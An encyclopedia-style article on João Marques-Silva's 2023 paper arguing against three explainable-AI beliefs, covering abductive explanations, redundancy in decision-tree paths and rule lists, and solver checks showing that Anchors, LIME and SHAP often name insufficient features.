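# João Marques-Silva's "Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods"

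## The paper and its definition of an explanation

"Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods – Initial Results" is a 2023 paper by the computer scientist João Marques-Silva. It concerns explainable AI (XAI), a field that develops methods meant to help people understand why a machine-learning model made a prediction. Formal methods use logic and mathematical proof to establish what a computer system can and cannot do. Marques-Silva argues that three common beliefs in XAI are false. He also argues that explanations with a logical guarantee should replace what he calls non-formal XAI in high-risk uses such as credit decisions or law enforcement.

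Marques-Silva posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2023. It accompanied a keynote at ICECCS, a conference on the engineering of complex computer systems. ICECCS's *Call for Participation* (2023) scheduled the keynote for 14 June in Toulouse. dblp's *27th ICECCS 2023* lists Marques-Silva as sole author and the paper as pages 12 to 21 of the proceedings. At the time, he was a senior researcher for the French research organisation CNRS at the computer-science institute IRIT in Toulouse. He left CNRS in March 2024 and now holds a research professorship at the University of Lleida from the Catalan institution ICREA, according to ICREA's *Marques Silva, Joao*.

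Marques-Silva earlier built his reputation on SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a 2009 award for "fundamental contributions to the development of high-performance Boolean satisfiability solvers". His account of explanation relies mainly on the same kind of program.

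The three beliefs, which he calls myths, come in this order:

1. Simple models such as decision trees and rule lists explain themselves.
2. Model-agnostic explainers, which explain a model from samples of its inputs and outputs without using its internal structure, name features that are sufficient for a prediction.
3. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members, measure how much each feature matters.

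The paper is an overview of results that Marques-Silva and his co-authors had published elsewhere. He refutes the first belief with theorems and worked examples, the second with an experiment in which a solver checked one tool's explanations, and the third with a few small functions constructed as counterexamples. The theorems hold for anyone who accepts their definitions. The experiment's results also depend on the models and datasets used, and the constructed counterexamples refute a universal claim without showing how often the failure occurs in practice. All three refutations rely on the same definition of an explanation.

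### Classifiers, instances and a running example

A classifier predicts a class for an input made up of features, such as a loan applicant's age and income, numbered 1 to m. Every feature has a domain of possible values, and the feature space 𝔽 is the set of all combinations of those values, whether or not they occur in practice. The classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to every point of 𝔽. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v = (v₁, …, vₘ) is an input and c = κ(v) is the predicted class.

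XAI methods explain a prediction in two main ways. Feature selection identifies a set of features that accounts for the prediction, while feature attribution scores every feature by importance. Marques-Silva's definition belongs to feature selection, although he later uses it to judge attribution too.

One of the paper's examples is small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each with the value 0 or 1, so there are sixteen points. The function outputs 1 at six of them (0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111) and 0 at the other ten. The string 0111 means that feature 1 is 0 and the rest are 1. The instance is (0,0,1,1), for which the function predicts 0.

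### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

A set of features X is sufficient if holding those features at the instance's values forces the same prediction, whatever the other features do:

∀x ∈ 𝔽: [ ⋀ᵢ∈X (xᵢ = vᵢ) ] → κ(x) = c

Marques-Silva calls such a set a weak abductive explanation. In the example, {1,2} is sufficient because the function outputs 0 at all four points that begin with 00. The set {1} is not sufficient, because the function outputs 1 at 0111, where feature 1 is also 0.

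An invented story in Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (2022) shows why sufficiency matters. Two friends apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank's AI rejects one, citing an age range of 30–45 and an income range of 50K–70K, and approves the other for exactly the same reasons. Because those reasons fit both outcomes, they don't explain either decision. A sufficient set avoids this problem because every input that matches it gets the same class.

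Sufficiency alone asks too little, though. The set of all features is always sufficient, for the trivial reason that it describes the instance completely. The definition therefore adds a second condition. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed:

AXp(X): X is sufficient, and for every t ∈ X the set X \ {t} is not sufficient

The example has two AXps, {1,2} and {2,4}. For the second, the points with feature 2 at 0 and feature 4 at 1 are 0001, 0011, 1001 and 1011, and the output is 0 at each. (The paper's Example 2 misprints "equal 1" where the values are 0.) Neither set can lose a member, because the output is not 0 at 0111, which matches the instance on features 1 and 4, or at 1010, which matches it on feature 2. It is normal for an instance to have several AXps. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes this for neural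 networks, where the same definition applies to numerical features that range over intervals. An AXp is a sufficient set with no removable features, but it need not be the smallest one, so another AXp of the same instance may have fewer features.

The definition dates from *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), which Marques-Silva wrote with Alexey Ignatiev and Nina Narodytska. The name refers to abduction in logic, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Here the observation is the prediction, and each hypothesis states that a feature has the value it takes in the instance. Marques-Silva acknowledges in *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026) that an equivalent notion for binary classifiers had appeared independently a few months earlier under the name PI-explanation.

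An AXp guarantees only the class that the model predicts. Two inputs that match the same AXp get the same class, but the model's confidence may be very different for each. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) proposes a stronger kind of explanation to address this.

### Contrastive explanations, duality and relevance

Where an AXp answers "why this prediction?", a contrastive explanation (CXp) answers "why not another one?". It is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed so that the prediction changes. A set Y passes the basic test if some point agrees with the instance on every feature outside Y and falls in a different class:

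∃x ∈ 𝔽: [ ⋀ᵢ∉Y (xᵢ = vᵢ) ] ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

Y is a CXp if it passes and no smaller set inside it does. Starting from 0011, changing feature 2 alone gives 0111, where the output is 1, so {2} is a CXp. Changing features 1 and 4 gives 1010, where the output is also 1. Changing either one alone leaves the output at 0, so {1,4} is also a CXp. There are no others.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. Building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis, Ignatiev, Narodytska, Nicholas Asher and Marques-Silva proved in 2020 that the AXps of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. If a set of fixed features misses some CXp, all the features of that CXp are free to vary and the prediction can change, so the set is not sufficient. If it hits every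 CXp, the free features contain no CXp, so the prediction cannot change. In the example, a set that hits both {2} and {1,4} must contain feature 2 and either 1 or 4, which gives the AXps {1,2} and {2,4} again.

A feature therefore occurs in some AXp if and only if it occurs in some CXp. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant to the instance if it occurs in at least one AXp, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. Here, features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant and feature 3 is irrelevant.

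A relevant feature can still be redundant in a given sufficient set, meaning that it can be dropped without losing sufficiency. For example, feature 1 is redundant in {1,2,4} but belongs to the AXp {1,2}. Irrelevance concerns a single instance. Feature 3 is irrelevant at (0,0,1,1) because no minimal reason for that prediction includes it, but it does affect the function elsewhere, since the output is 0 at 1000 and 1 at 1010. Marques-Silva's case against Shapley values depends on whether a good importance score must be zero for an irrelevant feature.

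### Computing an explanation

The usual way to find an AXp is the deletion algorithm. It starts with all features fixed at the instance's values, then releases them one at a time, checking each time whether the prediction can change. If it can't, the feature is unnecessary and stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes the feature again before moving on. On the running example, with the features taken in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the algorithm runs as follows.

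| Feature released | Features still fixed | Can the output become 1? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | No | Drop 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | Yes, at 0111 | Keep 2 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | No | Drop 3 |
| 4 | 2 | Yes, at 1010 | Keep 4 |

The algorithm returns {2,4}. In the reverse order, it would drop 4 and 3 and return {1,2}, so the order of the features determines which AXp it finds. The method is much older than XAI. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace it to 1991 work on inconsistent constraints and to Leslie Valiant's 1984 learning theory, and they cite an argument that it is already implicit in John Stuart Mill's 1843 writing.

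Four features form sixteen possible sets, but the algorithm needed only four checks here. With m features, there are 2ᵐ sets and the algorithm makes m checks. This is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, since fixing more features only removes points from consideration. Conversely, every subset of an insufficient set is insufficient. In the table, the algorithm kept feature 2 because {3,4} was not sufficient. Removing feature 2 from the final set would leave {4}, which is a subset of {3,4} and so is not sufficient either. The algorithm therefore never needs to check a kept feature again. Because of monotonicity, the definition of an AXp also needs to consider only single removals, as any smaller subset lies inside a set with one feature removed.

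Monotonicity depends on requiring a full guarantee. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, restates sufficiency as the requirement that the probability of the same prediction, given the fixed features, equals 1. If the threshold were only 60 per cent and all points counted equally, the empty set would pass, because the example function outputs 0 at ten of sixteen points (62.5 per cent). Fixing feature 3 at 1 lowers the share to four of eight points (50 per cent), so the set containing only that feature would fail. The shortcut is no longer safe when adding a feature can make a passing set fail.

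Each check in the deletion algorithm is a search for a counterexample, a point that agrees with the instance on the fixed features S and yet falls in another class:

∃x ∈ 𝔽: [ ⋀ᵢ∈S (xᵢ = vᵢ) ] ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

With sixteen points one can look through a table. Thirty yes-or-no features already give more than a billion points, and this is where the solver comes in. One first translates the model into logic. The example function, for instance, is equivalent to

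(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₄)

If feature 2 is fixed at 0 and feature 4 at 1, all three parts are false whatever the values of features 1 and 3, because each part contains x₂ or ¬x₄. So {2,4} is sufficient. This argument covers all four combinations of those values without checking them one by one. A SAT solver does this kind of reasoning on a far larger scale, and either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend the method to formulas with arithmetic and other richer expressions, which models with numerical features may need.

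A linear number of checks can still take more than linear time, because a single check can be hard. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Marques-Silva replies that the worst case is a poor guide to practice, and reports in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) that modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. How much this helps depends on the type of model, and large neural networks remain out of reach for plain AXps.

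Finding a *smallest* AXp is harder still, and *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* uses hitting sets to find one. The procedure picks a smallest candidate, uses the solver to search for a counterexample, and records which free features differ between the counterexample and the instance. The next candidate must contain at least one of those features. In the example, the first candidate is the empty set. If the solver returns 0111, feature 2 must be included. The candidate {2} then fails at 1010, so feature 1 or feature 4 must be added, and either choice gives an AXp. The extra effort may bring little benefit, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found no significant reduction in size in the existing experiments.

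### What the definition stipulates

The paper requires an explanation to be sufficient over the whole feature space and to contain nothing superfluous. This definition is a choice, and the rest of the paper depends on it, including the theorems that establish the duality and the correctness of the algorithm.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev appeal to Occam's razor to justify requiring that an explanation contain no superfluous features. Some limit on length is hard to avoid, because the full list of features is always sufficient. But one can want short explanations without requiring that every superfluous feature be removed, and a defender of decision trees may well take that position.

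Sufficiency over the whole feature space is the more contestable requirement. The space includes combinations that may never occur, such as an applicant aged 19 with thirty years of employment, and one such combination is enough to disqualify an explanation. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva describes a weaker requirement, under which explanations for neural networks need to hold only within some distance of the instance. The choice of which points to consider also affects which features count as relevant. If 1010 never occurs in practice and is left out of the example, {2} becomes sufficient by itself, because 1010 was the only point with feature 2 at 0 and output 1. {2} is also the only AXp, because every set that lacks feature 2 still fails at 0111. Features 1 and 4 become irrelevant, although the function's output is unchanged at the fifteen remaining points.

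## Are decision trees and rule lists their own explanations?

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) first rejects the belief that some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the answers lead from a root node down to a leaf, which gives the class. A decision list, or rule list, is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule whose condition holds decides the class. A person can trace either model's reasoning by hand. The belief dates back to at least 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "trees rate an A+" on interpretability.

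The best-known advocate of this view is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Rudin objects to explaining a complicated model with a second, simpler one. She argues that the simpler model cannot match the complicated one everywhere, since it could then replace it. Interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the model computes. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

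Marques-Silva's argument against the belief has four steps:

1. Interpretability has no rigorous definition.
2. People want interpretable models so that they can understand predictions, so one may equate interpretability with short explanations from which nothing can be removed.
3. The explanation that a tree offers is the path from root to leaf, and this path often contains features that can be removed.
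4. Trees therefore do not supply such explanations, and someone has to compute them.

Rudin accepts the first step, and holds that interpretability depends on the domain and cannot have an all-purpose definition. Most of the disagreement is about the second step, which is a stipulation. Theorems and experiments support the third step.

### The path through a tree

Marques-Silva adapted his example from a tree that Rudin and two colleagues had published in 2019, in work on learning optimal trees. It has five yes-or-no features, which describe moves in tic-tac-toe, and it predicts 1 exactly when

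x₁ ∨ [(x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₄ ∨ x₅)]

The tree tests feature 1 at its root and predicts 1 if the value is 1. Otherwise it tests feature 2, and also feature 3 if feature 2 is 0. If features 2 and 3 are both 0, it predicts 0. If either is 1, it tests feature 4, and also feature 5 if feature 4 is 0.

For the input (0,0,1,0,1), the tree predicts 1 after testing all five features. But {3,5} is sufficient for that prediction, because x₃ = 1 makes the first bracket true and x₅ = 1 makes the second true, whatever the other features are. Neither feature is enough alone, so {3,5} is an AXp. Features 1, 2 and 4 are on the path only because a 1 at any of them would have sent the input down a different branch. Any two paths in a tree must conflict on some feature so that each input reaches exactly one leaf. A path can therefore include tests that directed the input but were not needed to determine its class.

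The same comparison for all eight leaves gives this table.

| Leaf | Prediction | Features on the path | AXp | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 3 | 1 | 1 | {1} | 0% |
| Node 6 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | {1,2,3} | 0% |
| Node 9 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | {2,4} | 33% |
| Node 11 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {3,4} | 50% |
| Node 12 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | {1,4,5} | 25% |
| Node 13 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | {2,5} | 50% |
| Node 14 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | {1,4,5} | 40% |
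| Node 15 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | {3,5} | 60% |

The published table gives 40 per cent for node 12 and 60 per cent for node 13, but the sets in those rows work out to 25 and 50 per cent, the figures used here. With either pair of figures, six of the eight paths contain something that can be removed, even though the learning algorithm had optimised the tree for both accuracy and size.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives polynomial-time algorithms for removing the surplus features. The algorithms use the fact that a set of features is sufficient if every path to another class conflicts with the instance on at least one feature in the set. In the example tree, three leaves predict 0. Node 6 requires feature 3 to be 0, and nodes 12 and 14 require feature 5 to be 0, so fixing both features at 1 makes all three leaves unreachable.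 Checking this takes a pass through the tree instead of a search through the feature space. The same comparison gives contrastive explanations (CXps). The input (0,0,1,0,1) differs from the path to node 6 only in feature 3 and from the path to node 14 only in feature 5, so {3} and {5} are its CXps.

### How much redundancy there is

Izza and colleagues proved that the redundancy has no upper limit, because a path can test every feature of a model when one would suffice. An example is the function that outputs 1 if any of its m features is 1. When all features are 0, changing any one of them changes the output, so the path for that input must test all m. If the last feature tested on that path is 1 instead, the new path still tests all m features, but the last one alone is sufficient for the output. Reordering the tests does not remove the redundancy, because every tree that computes the function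 has such a path.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), an earlier version of the work, used a function that outputs 1 if both features in some pair are 1. The path in its decision tree can grow with the number of features, while the explanation still contains only two. The 2022 paper also proves that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without any redundancy. It argues, but does not prove, that such functions are unlikely to occur in practice.

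Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on public datasets with two standard tools and found redundant paths in most cases. In some trees, those paths covered as much as 98 per cent of the feature space. Even a tree for PlayTennis, a tiny textbook dataset, had a redundant path, which tested humidity and then outlook although an overcast outlook was enough for the prediction.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, measured the share of removable features for every instance in their datasets. For trees with a maximum depth of six or eight from the commercial tool Interpretable AI, the worst dataset average was about 60 per cent of the features on a path. The worst average was higher for ITI, an older tree learner, and about 50 per cent for rule lists from the CN2 algorithm. These are the highest averages rather than typical ones, and many datasets also contained instances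 with no removable features. Each check took a small fraction of a second.

### Rule lists

With a rule list, the obvious explanation can be wrong as well as too long. Marques-Silva's example has six features:

- R1: if x₁ ∧ x₃, predict 1
- R2: else if x₂ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₆, predict 0
- R3: else if ¬x₁ ∧ x₃, predict 1
- R4: else if x₄ ∧ x₆, predict 0
- R5: else if ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₃, predict 1
- R6: else if x₆, predict 0
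- Otherwise, predict 1

For (0,1,0,1,0,1), R2 fires and the prediction is 0. The rule's own condition, {2,4,6}, is not sufficient for this prediction, because if features 1 and 3 were both 1, R1 would fire first and predict 1. Adding feature 3 blocks R1 and gives {2,3,4,6}. Feature 2 is now unnecessary, because with x₃ = 0 and x₄ = x₆ = 1 either R2 or R4 must fire, and both predict 0. Removing it leaves {3,4,6}, which is an AXp.

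Feature 2 is redundant in {2,3,4,6}, but by Marques-Silva's own definition it is relevant to the instance, and his conclusion that it is irrelevant is a slip. One can also block R1 with feature 1, which gives {1,2,4,6}. Nothing can be removed from this set. In particular, without feature 2 the input could have x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and R3 would then predict 1. So {1,2,4,6} is a second AXp, and it contains feature 2.

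The second AXp also weakens the example as evidence of redundancy. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a method that a careful person might follow by hand. It takes the features of the rule that fires and adds, for each earlier rule with a different prediction, the first feature whose value blocks that rule. Here the method gives {1,2,4,6}, which has no redundant features. On another of their lists, the rule that fires requires all five features to be 1, so the method gives all five. Three of these are redundant, because other rules in that list predict 1 whenever features 1 and 2 are 1 and any of the remaining three is 0, which makes {1,2} sufficient.

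A third list in the same paper gives some unintended support to their general point that people struggle to find irreducible explanations by inspection. They give {1,2} as an irreducible explanation, but in the list as printed, feature 1 alone is enough. When feature 1 is 0, only rules that predict 1 can fire, and two of those rules together cover every case. For lists of unlimited length, finding one AXp is provably hard computationally, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether any change of features would change the prediction is NP-complete.

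Neither result matters much for a list as short as Rudin's. Its three rules predict re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Since all three rules predict the same class, it doesn't matter whether an earlier one fires first. The condition of the rule that fires is enough to guarantee the prediction, and no part of it can be dropped. Redundancy appears only in the default case. For a woman of 40 with one prior offence, the number of offences blocks the second and third rules, and either her age or her sex blocks the first, so an explanation needs only two of the three features.

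### What "interpretable" should mean

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees are not interpretable "as long as" interpretability equates with succinct explanations. They proved this conditional claim, but a defender of trees has good reasons to hesitate before equating the two.

Marques-Silva acknowledges that a redundant path is still a sufficient set of features, and so a correct explanation. Rudin's claim is about models that a person can inspect as a whole. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, and values sparse models because they let people see how the variables act together. The set {3,5} explains one prediction of the example tree with the fewest features, but a reader has to look at the tree to find out what it would predict if feature 3 were 0.

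Marques-Silva objects that redundancy directs attention to features the prediction does not need, and that it can push an explanation past the small number of items people can keep in mind. The first objection has some force. Someone who reads that x₁ = 0 was among the reasons for the prediction at (0,0,1,0,1) may wrongly suppose that changing feature 1 would help to change the outcome. Izza and colleagues warn that in medicine, surplus conditions may distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

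The second objection appeals to a limit, also cited by Rudin, of about seven items (plus or minus two) that people can handle at once. The objection matters for bigger trees, since five features are within the limit, as are most paths in a tree of depth six or eight. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease and found a path with 19 tests, at least ten of which could be removed. However, the experiments all counted features and did not test whether people understand the shorter explanations better.

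Marques-Silva argues that if redundancy is harmless in a small tree, one could equally well report every feature as the explanation. This holds for trees like those in the theorem, whose paths list every feature, but not for small trees in general. If a tree of depth six is built over fifty features, each path contains at most six of them, and a reader who can tolerate two surplus features in a path may not tolerate the other forty-four as well.

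Marques-Silva and Ignatiev name the ease of explaining trees as an important reason to keep using such models. On this view, a tree is worth choosing in a high-stakes setting because a program can quickly compute explanations of it that are guaranteed to be correct, even if the tree's own paths are not the best explanations.

Rudin's own group has since accepted that paths can contain redundant features, but still holds that trees are interpretable. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Rudin, starts from the fact that many different trees can compute the same function. On the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues found an average of about 12,800 near-optimal trees of depth three or less, which computed only about 2,100 distinct functions. Which features appear on a path therefore depends partly on an arbitrary order of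 tests. To remove this dependence, they rewrite the tree as a minimal set of sufficient conditions. The tic-tac-toe tree then predicts 1 if x₁ is 1, or if at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1 and at least one of x₄ and x₅ is 1. It predicts 0 if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 0, or if x₁, x₄ and x₅ are all 0. Listed separately, these are seven conditions, the same seven distinct AXps as in the table. McTavish and colleagues argue that the result "remains globally interpretable" and gives explanations without redundancy.

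The rewritten form need not be larger than the tree, but finding it can take exponential time because McTavish and colleagues' method first lists every AXp for each class. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) construct trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes in which one instance has at least 2ʳ AXps. For r = 20, the tree has 123 nodes and the instance has more than a million AXps. They also show how to perform the same tasks in polynomial time without the rewriting. McTavish and colleagues had claimed efficiency only for trees with few leaves, so the dispute is more about algorithms than about whether small trees are interpretable.

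Marques-Silva nevertheless wrote in 2026 that proposals to use interpretable models in place of complex ones have been "largely discredited". He cites three of his own papers and one by McTavish and colleagues, who conclude the opposite about trees. The results support a narrower claim, that a path or a rule is often not an irreducible explanation. They don't undermine Rudin's main reason for preferring interpretable models, that explanations of black boxes are often unfaithful to the model. Marques-Silva largely agrees with her on that point.

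## Do model-agnostic explainers name sufficient features?

Many models are too complicated to inspect, and their owners may not disclose how the models work. Model-agnostic explainers avoid the problem by running the model on many inputs and analyzing only the outputs. The second belief Marques-Silva rejects is that the features these tools name are sufficient for the prediction. His main example is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Anchors* (2018).

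### How Anchors finds a rule

An anchor is an if-then rule that the instance satisfies. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The rule is that the model predicts the higher income if the person's country is the US, they are married and they work more than 45 hours a week.

Anchors starts with an empty rule, which matches every input, and forms candidates by adding one condition. To rate a candidate, it generates inputs that match the rule, runs the model on them and measures how often the prediction stays the same. It samples most from the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, which reduces the number of model runs. It then adds another condition to each of the ten best candidates and repeats the process. Among the rules whose rating passes a threshold, it returns the one that applies to the most inputs.

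The threshold is for precision. For a model f, an instance x and a rule A,

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is drawn from D(z | A)

Here D is a distribution over altered versions of the instance, and D(z | A) is the part of it that satisfies the rule. An anchor must have a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Since sampling gives only an estimate, they guarantee this with high probability rather than certainty:

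P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05

For tabular data, the distribution D comes from a validation dataset. Anchors fixes the features in the rule and samples the rest of the row as a whole, so common combinations of the other features count for more than rare ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduce anchors by writing that an anchor fixes the prediction locally, so that changes to the other features "do not matter". Marques-Silva quotes this sentence and reads it as a claim of sufficiency, but he does not quote the next one, where they add that the prediction is "(almost) always the same". Their earlier version of the work has a similar mismatch, since it is titled *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) but it too defines precision as an average over a sampling distribution.

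### Testing anchors with a solver

The features in an anchor form a sufficient set if the other features do not matter. Marques-Silva tests an anchor with the counterexample search from the deletion algorithm. With the model translated into logic, a solver looks for an input that satisfies the anchor but gets a different prediction. If there is none, the anchor is sufficient.

The results in the 2023 paper come from *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019). They tested boosted trees, in which many small decision trees each add a number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. They translated the model into logic using one implication for each path, which gives the tree's contribution when the tests on that path hold, and one sum for each class.

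Marques-Silva illustrates the test with a toy model that classifies animals using seven trees, each of which checks one feature. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with a rule based on the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins (the example lists the pit viper as toothless). A toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule omits the tail, which is the only feature the amphibian tree checks, and includes hair and teeth, which no tree checks.

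An AXp for the same prediction consists of no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Each condition keeps the score of one of the six rival classes low, so the model predicts "reptile" whether or not the animal is venomous, even though venom is the only feature the reptile tree tests.

For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained models with 50 trees per class, each of depth three, on five public datasets. The adult dataset concerns income, lending concerns bad loans, rcdv and compas concern reoffending, and german concerns credit risk. Anchors explained the prediction for every distinct instance, and the solver sorted the explanations into three groups:

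- Incorrect: the features are not sufficient.
- Redundant: the features are sufficient, but at least one can be removed.
- Correct: the features form an AXp.

They ran the same test on LIME, an older tool by Ribeiro and colleagues that weights features by their local influence. Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020) added results for SHAP, which also scores features.

| Dataset | Instances | Anchors: incorrect | Anchors: redundant | Anchors: correct | LIME: incorrect | SHAP: incorrect |
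|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| rcdv | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 60.4% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 63.0% |

Anchors did worse than LIME on every dataset except lending, although its designers had presented it as an improvement. LIME had some advantage, because the user must specify how many features it returns, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of an AXp they had already computed. The LIME and SHAP results are also weaker evidence for the paper's claim, because both tools were designed to score features rather than to find a sufficient set.

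The incorrect anchors were mostly too short. On german, an anchor had 2.2 features on average, while the AXps had 9.0 of the 21 available. On rcdv the averages were 3.3 and 6.0. On lending they were almost equal, at 1.3 and 1.4. Ribeiro and colleagues had noticed that a very high or very low credit score alone determined their own lending model's prediction, and a rule that short is easy to find by sampling.

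### How often anchors fail

A single counterexample anywhere in feature space makes an anchor incorrect, whereas Anchors allows exceptions by design. Suppose a rule fixes three of twelve yes-or-no features. The other nine have 512 combinations. If all are equally likely, the model can predict another class for 25 of them and the rule still has a precision above 95 per cent, but the solver rejects the rule if it finds any one of those 25.

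*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), which introduced PI-explanations, noted the difference before the experiment, calling an anchor "a probabilistic extension" of a PI-explanation. Anchors are still defined the same way. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, requires only that a rule meet the precision threshold with high probability.

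Anchors did well by its own measure, which is how often the model makes the expected prediction on test cases that match an anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on three of the same datasets, with larger boosted-tree models, and the rate was 96.2 per cent on adult, 94.8 per cent on rcdv and 99.3 per cent on lending. These figures are compatible with the solver's, because almost every anchor on rcdv can have a counterexample somewhere while about 95 per cent of the matching test cases still get the expected prediction.

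They also ran a study with 26 students, who saw explanations and then predicted the model's output on new inputs or answered "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, the students were right in 93 to 100 per cent of the cases they attempted, depending on the task, compared with 57.5 to 98.1 per cent after one LIME explanation. So anchors can help people predict a model's behaviour on typical inputs, an effect the solver experiment did not measure.

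Marques-Silva's co-authors answered the complaint about single counterexamples by counting the counterexamples. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues used a program that estimates how many solutions a logical formula has. They divided the number of inputs that satisfy the anchor and get the same prediction by the total number that satisfy the anchor. If every input counts equally, this fraction is the anchor's precision.

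They applied the method to binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, and checked anchors for 300 random test inputs from each of three datasets. The anchors' reported precision averaged above 0.99. The precision calculated by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 for adult, 0.25 for rcdv and 0.13 for lending. The counter guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, but earlier studies had found typical errors of about 4 per cent.

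Narodytska and colleagues then counted only inputs near the instance, defined as those that differ from it in at most half of the features outside the anchor. The gaps narrowed to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08. Ignatiev gives the corresponding precisions:

| Dataset | Reported by Anchors | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| rcdv | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
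| lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are "unrealistically high" for several datasets, but the counts don't fully support this. Anchors estimates precision under a distribution taken from data, while the counter weights every combination of values equally, however rare, so the two can differ even if both are accurate. The counts do show that a reported precision of 0.99 applies only to inputs like those in the data and can be far too high for others, which matters if the model is later used on a different population. An AXp's guarantee holds under any distribution because it covers every input.

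### Counterexamples that cannot occur

Some of the solver's counterexamples may be impossible. The adult dataset, for example, records a person's sex and whether the person is a husband, and the feature space allows a female husband. Marques-Silva acknowledges this objection to the experiment. Ignatiev likewise states that the negative results assume explanations should hold over the whole feature space, and adds that logic-based methods can take a smaller space into account.

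Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, added background knowledge to the check in the form of rules inferred from data. A counterexample then has to satisfy the rules as well as the anchor, so the solver finds fewer counterexamples and more explanations pass. Without these rules, SHAP's explanations were correct about 40 per cent of the time on most datasets, and Anchors and LIME mostly scored below 20 per cent on several types of model. With them, typical figures rose to more than 80 per cent for SHAP, 60 per cent for Anchors and 40 per cent for LIME.

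"Correct" has a looser meaning here than in the earlier experiment because it includes sets that would still be sufficient without some of their features. Yu and colleagues warn that some correct explanations are too large to interpret.

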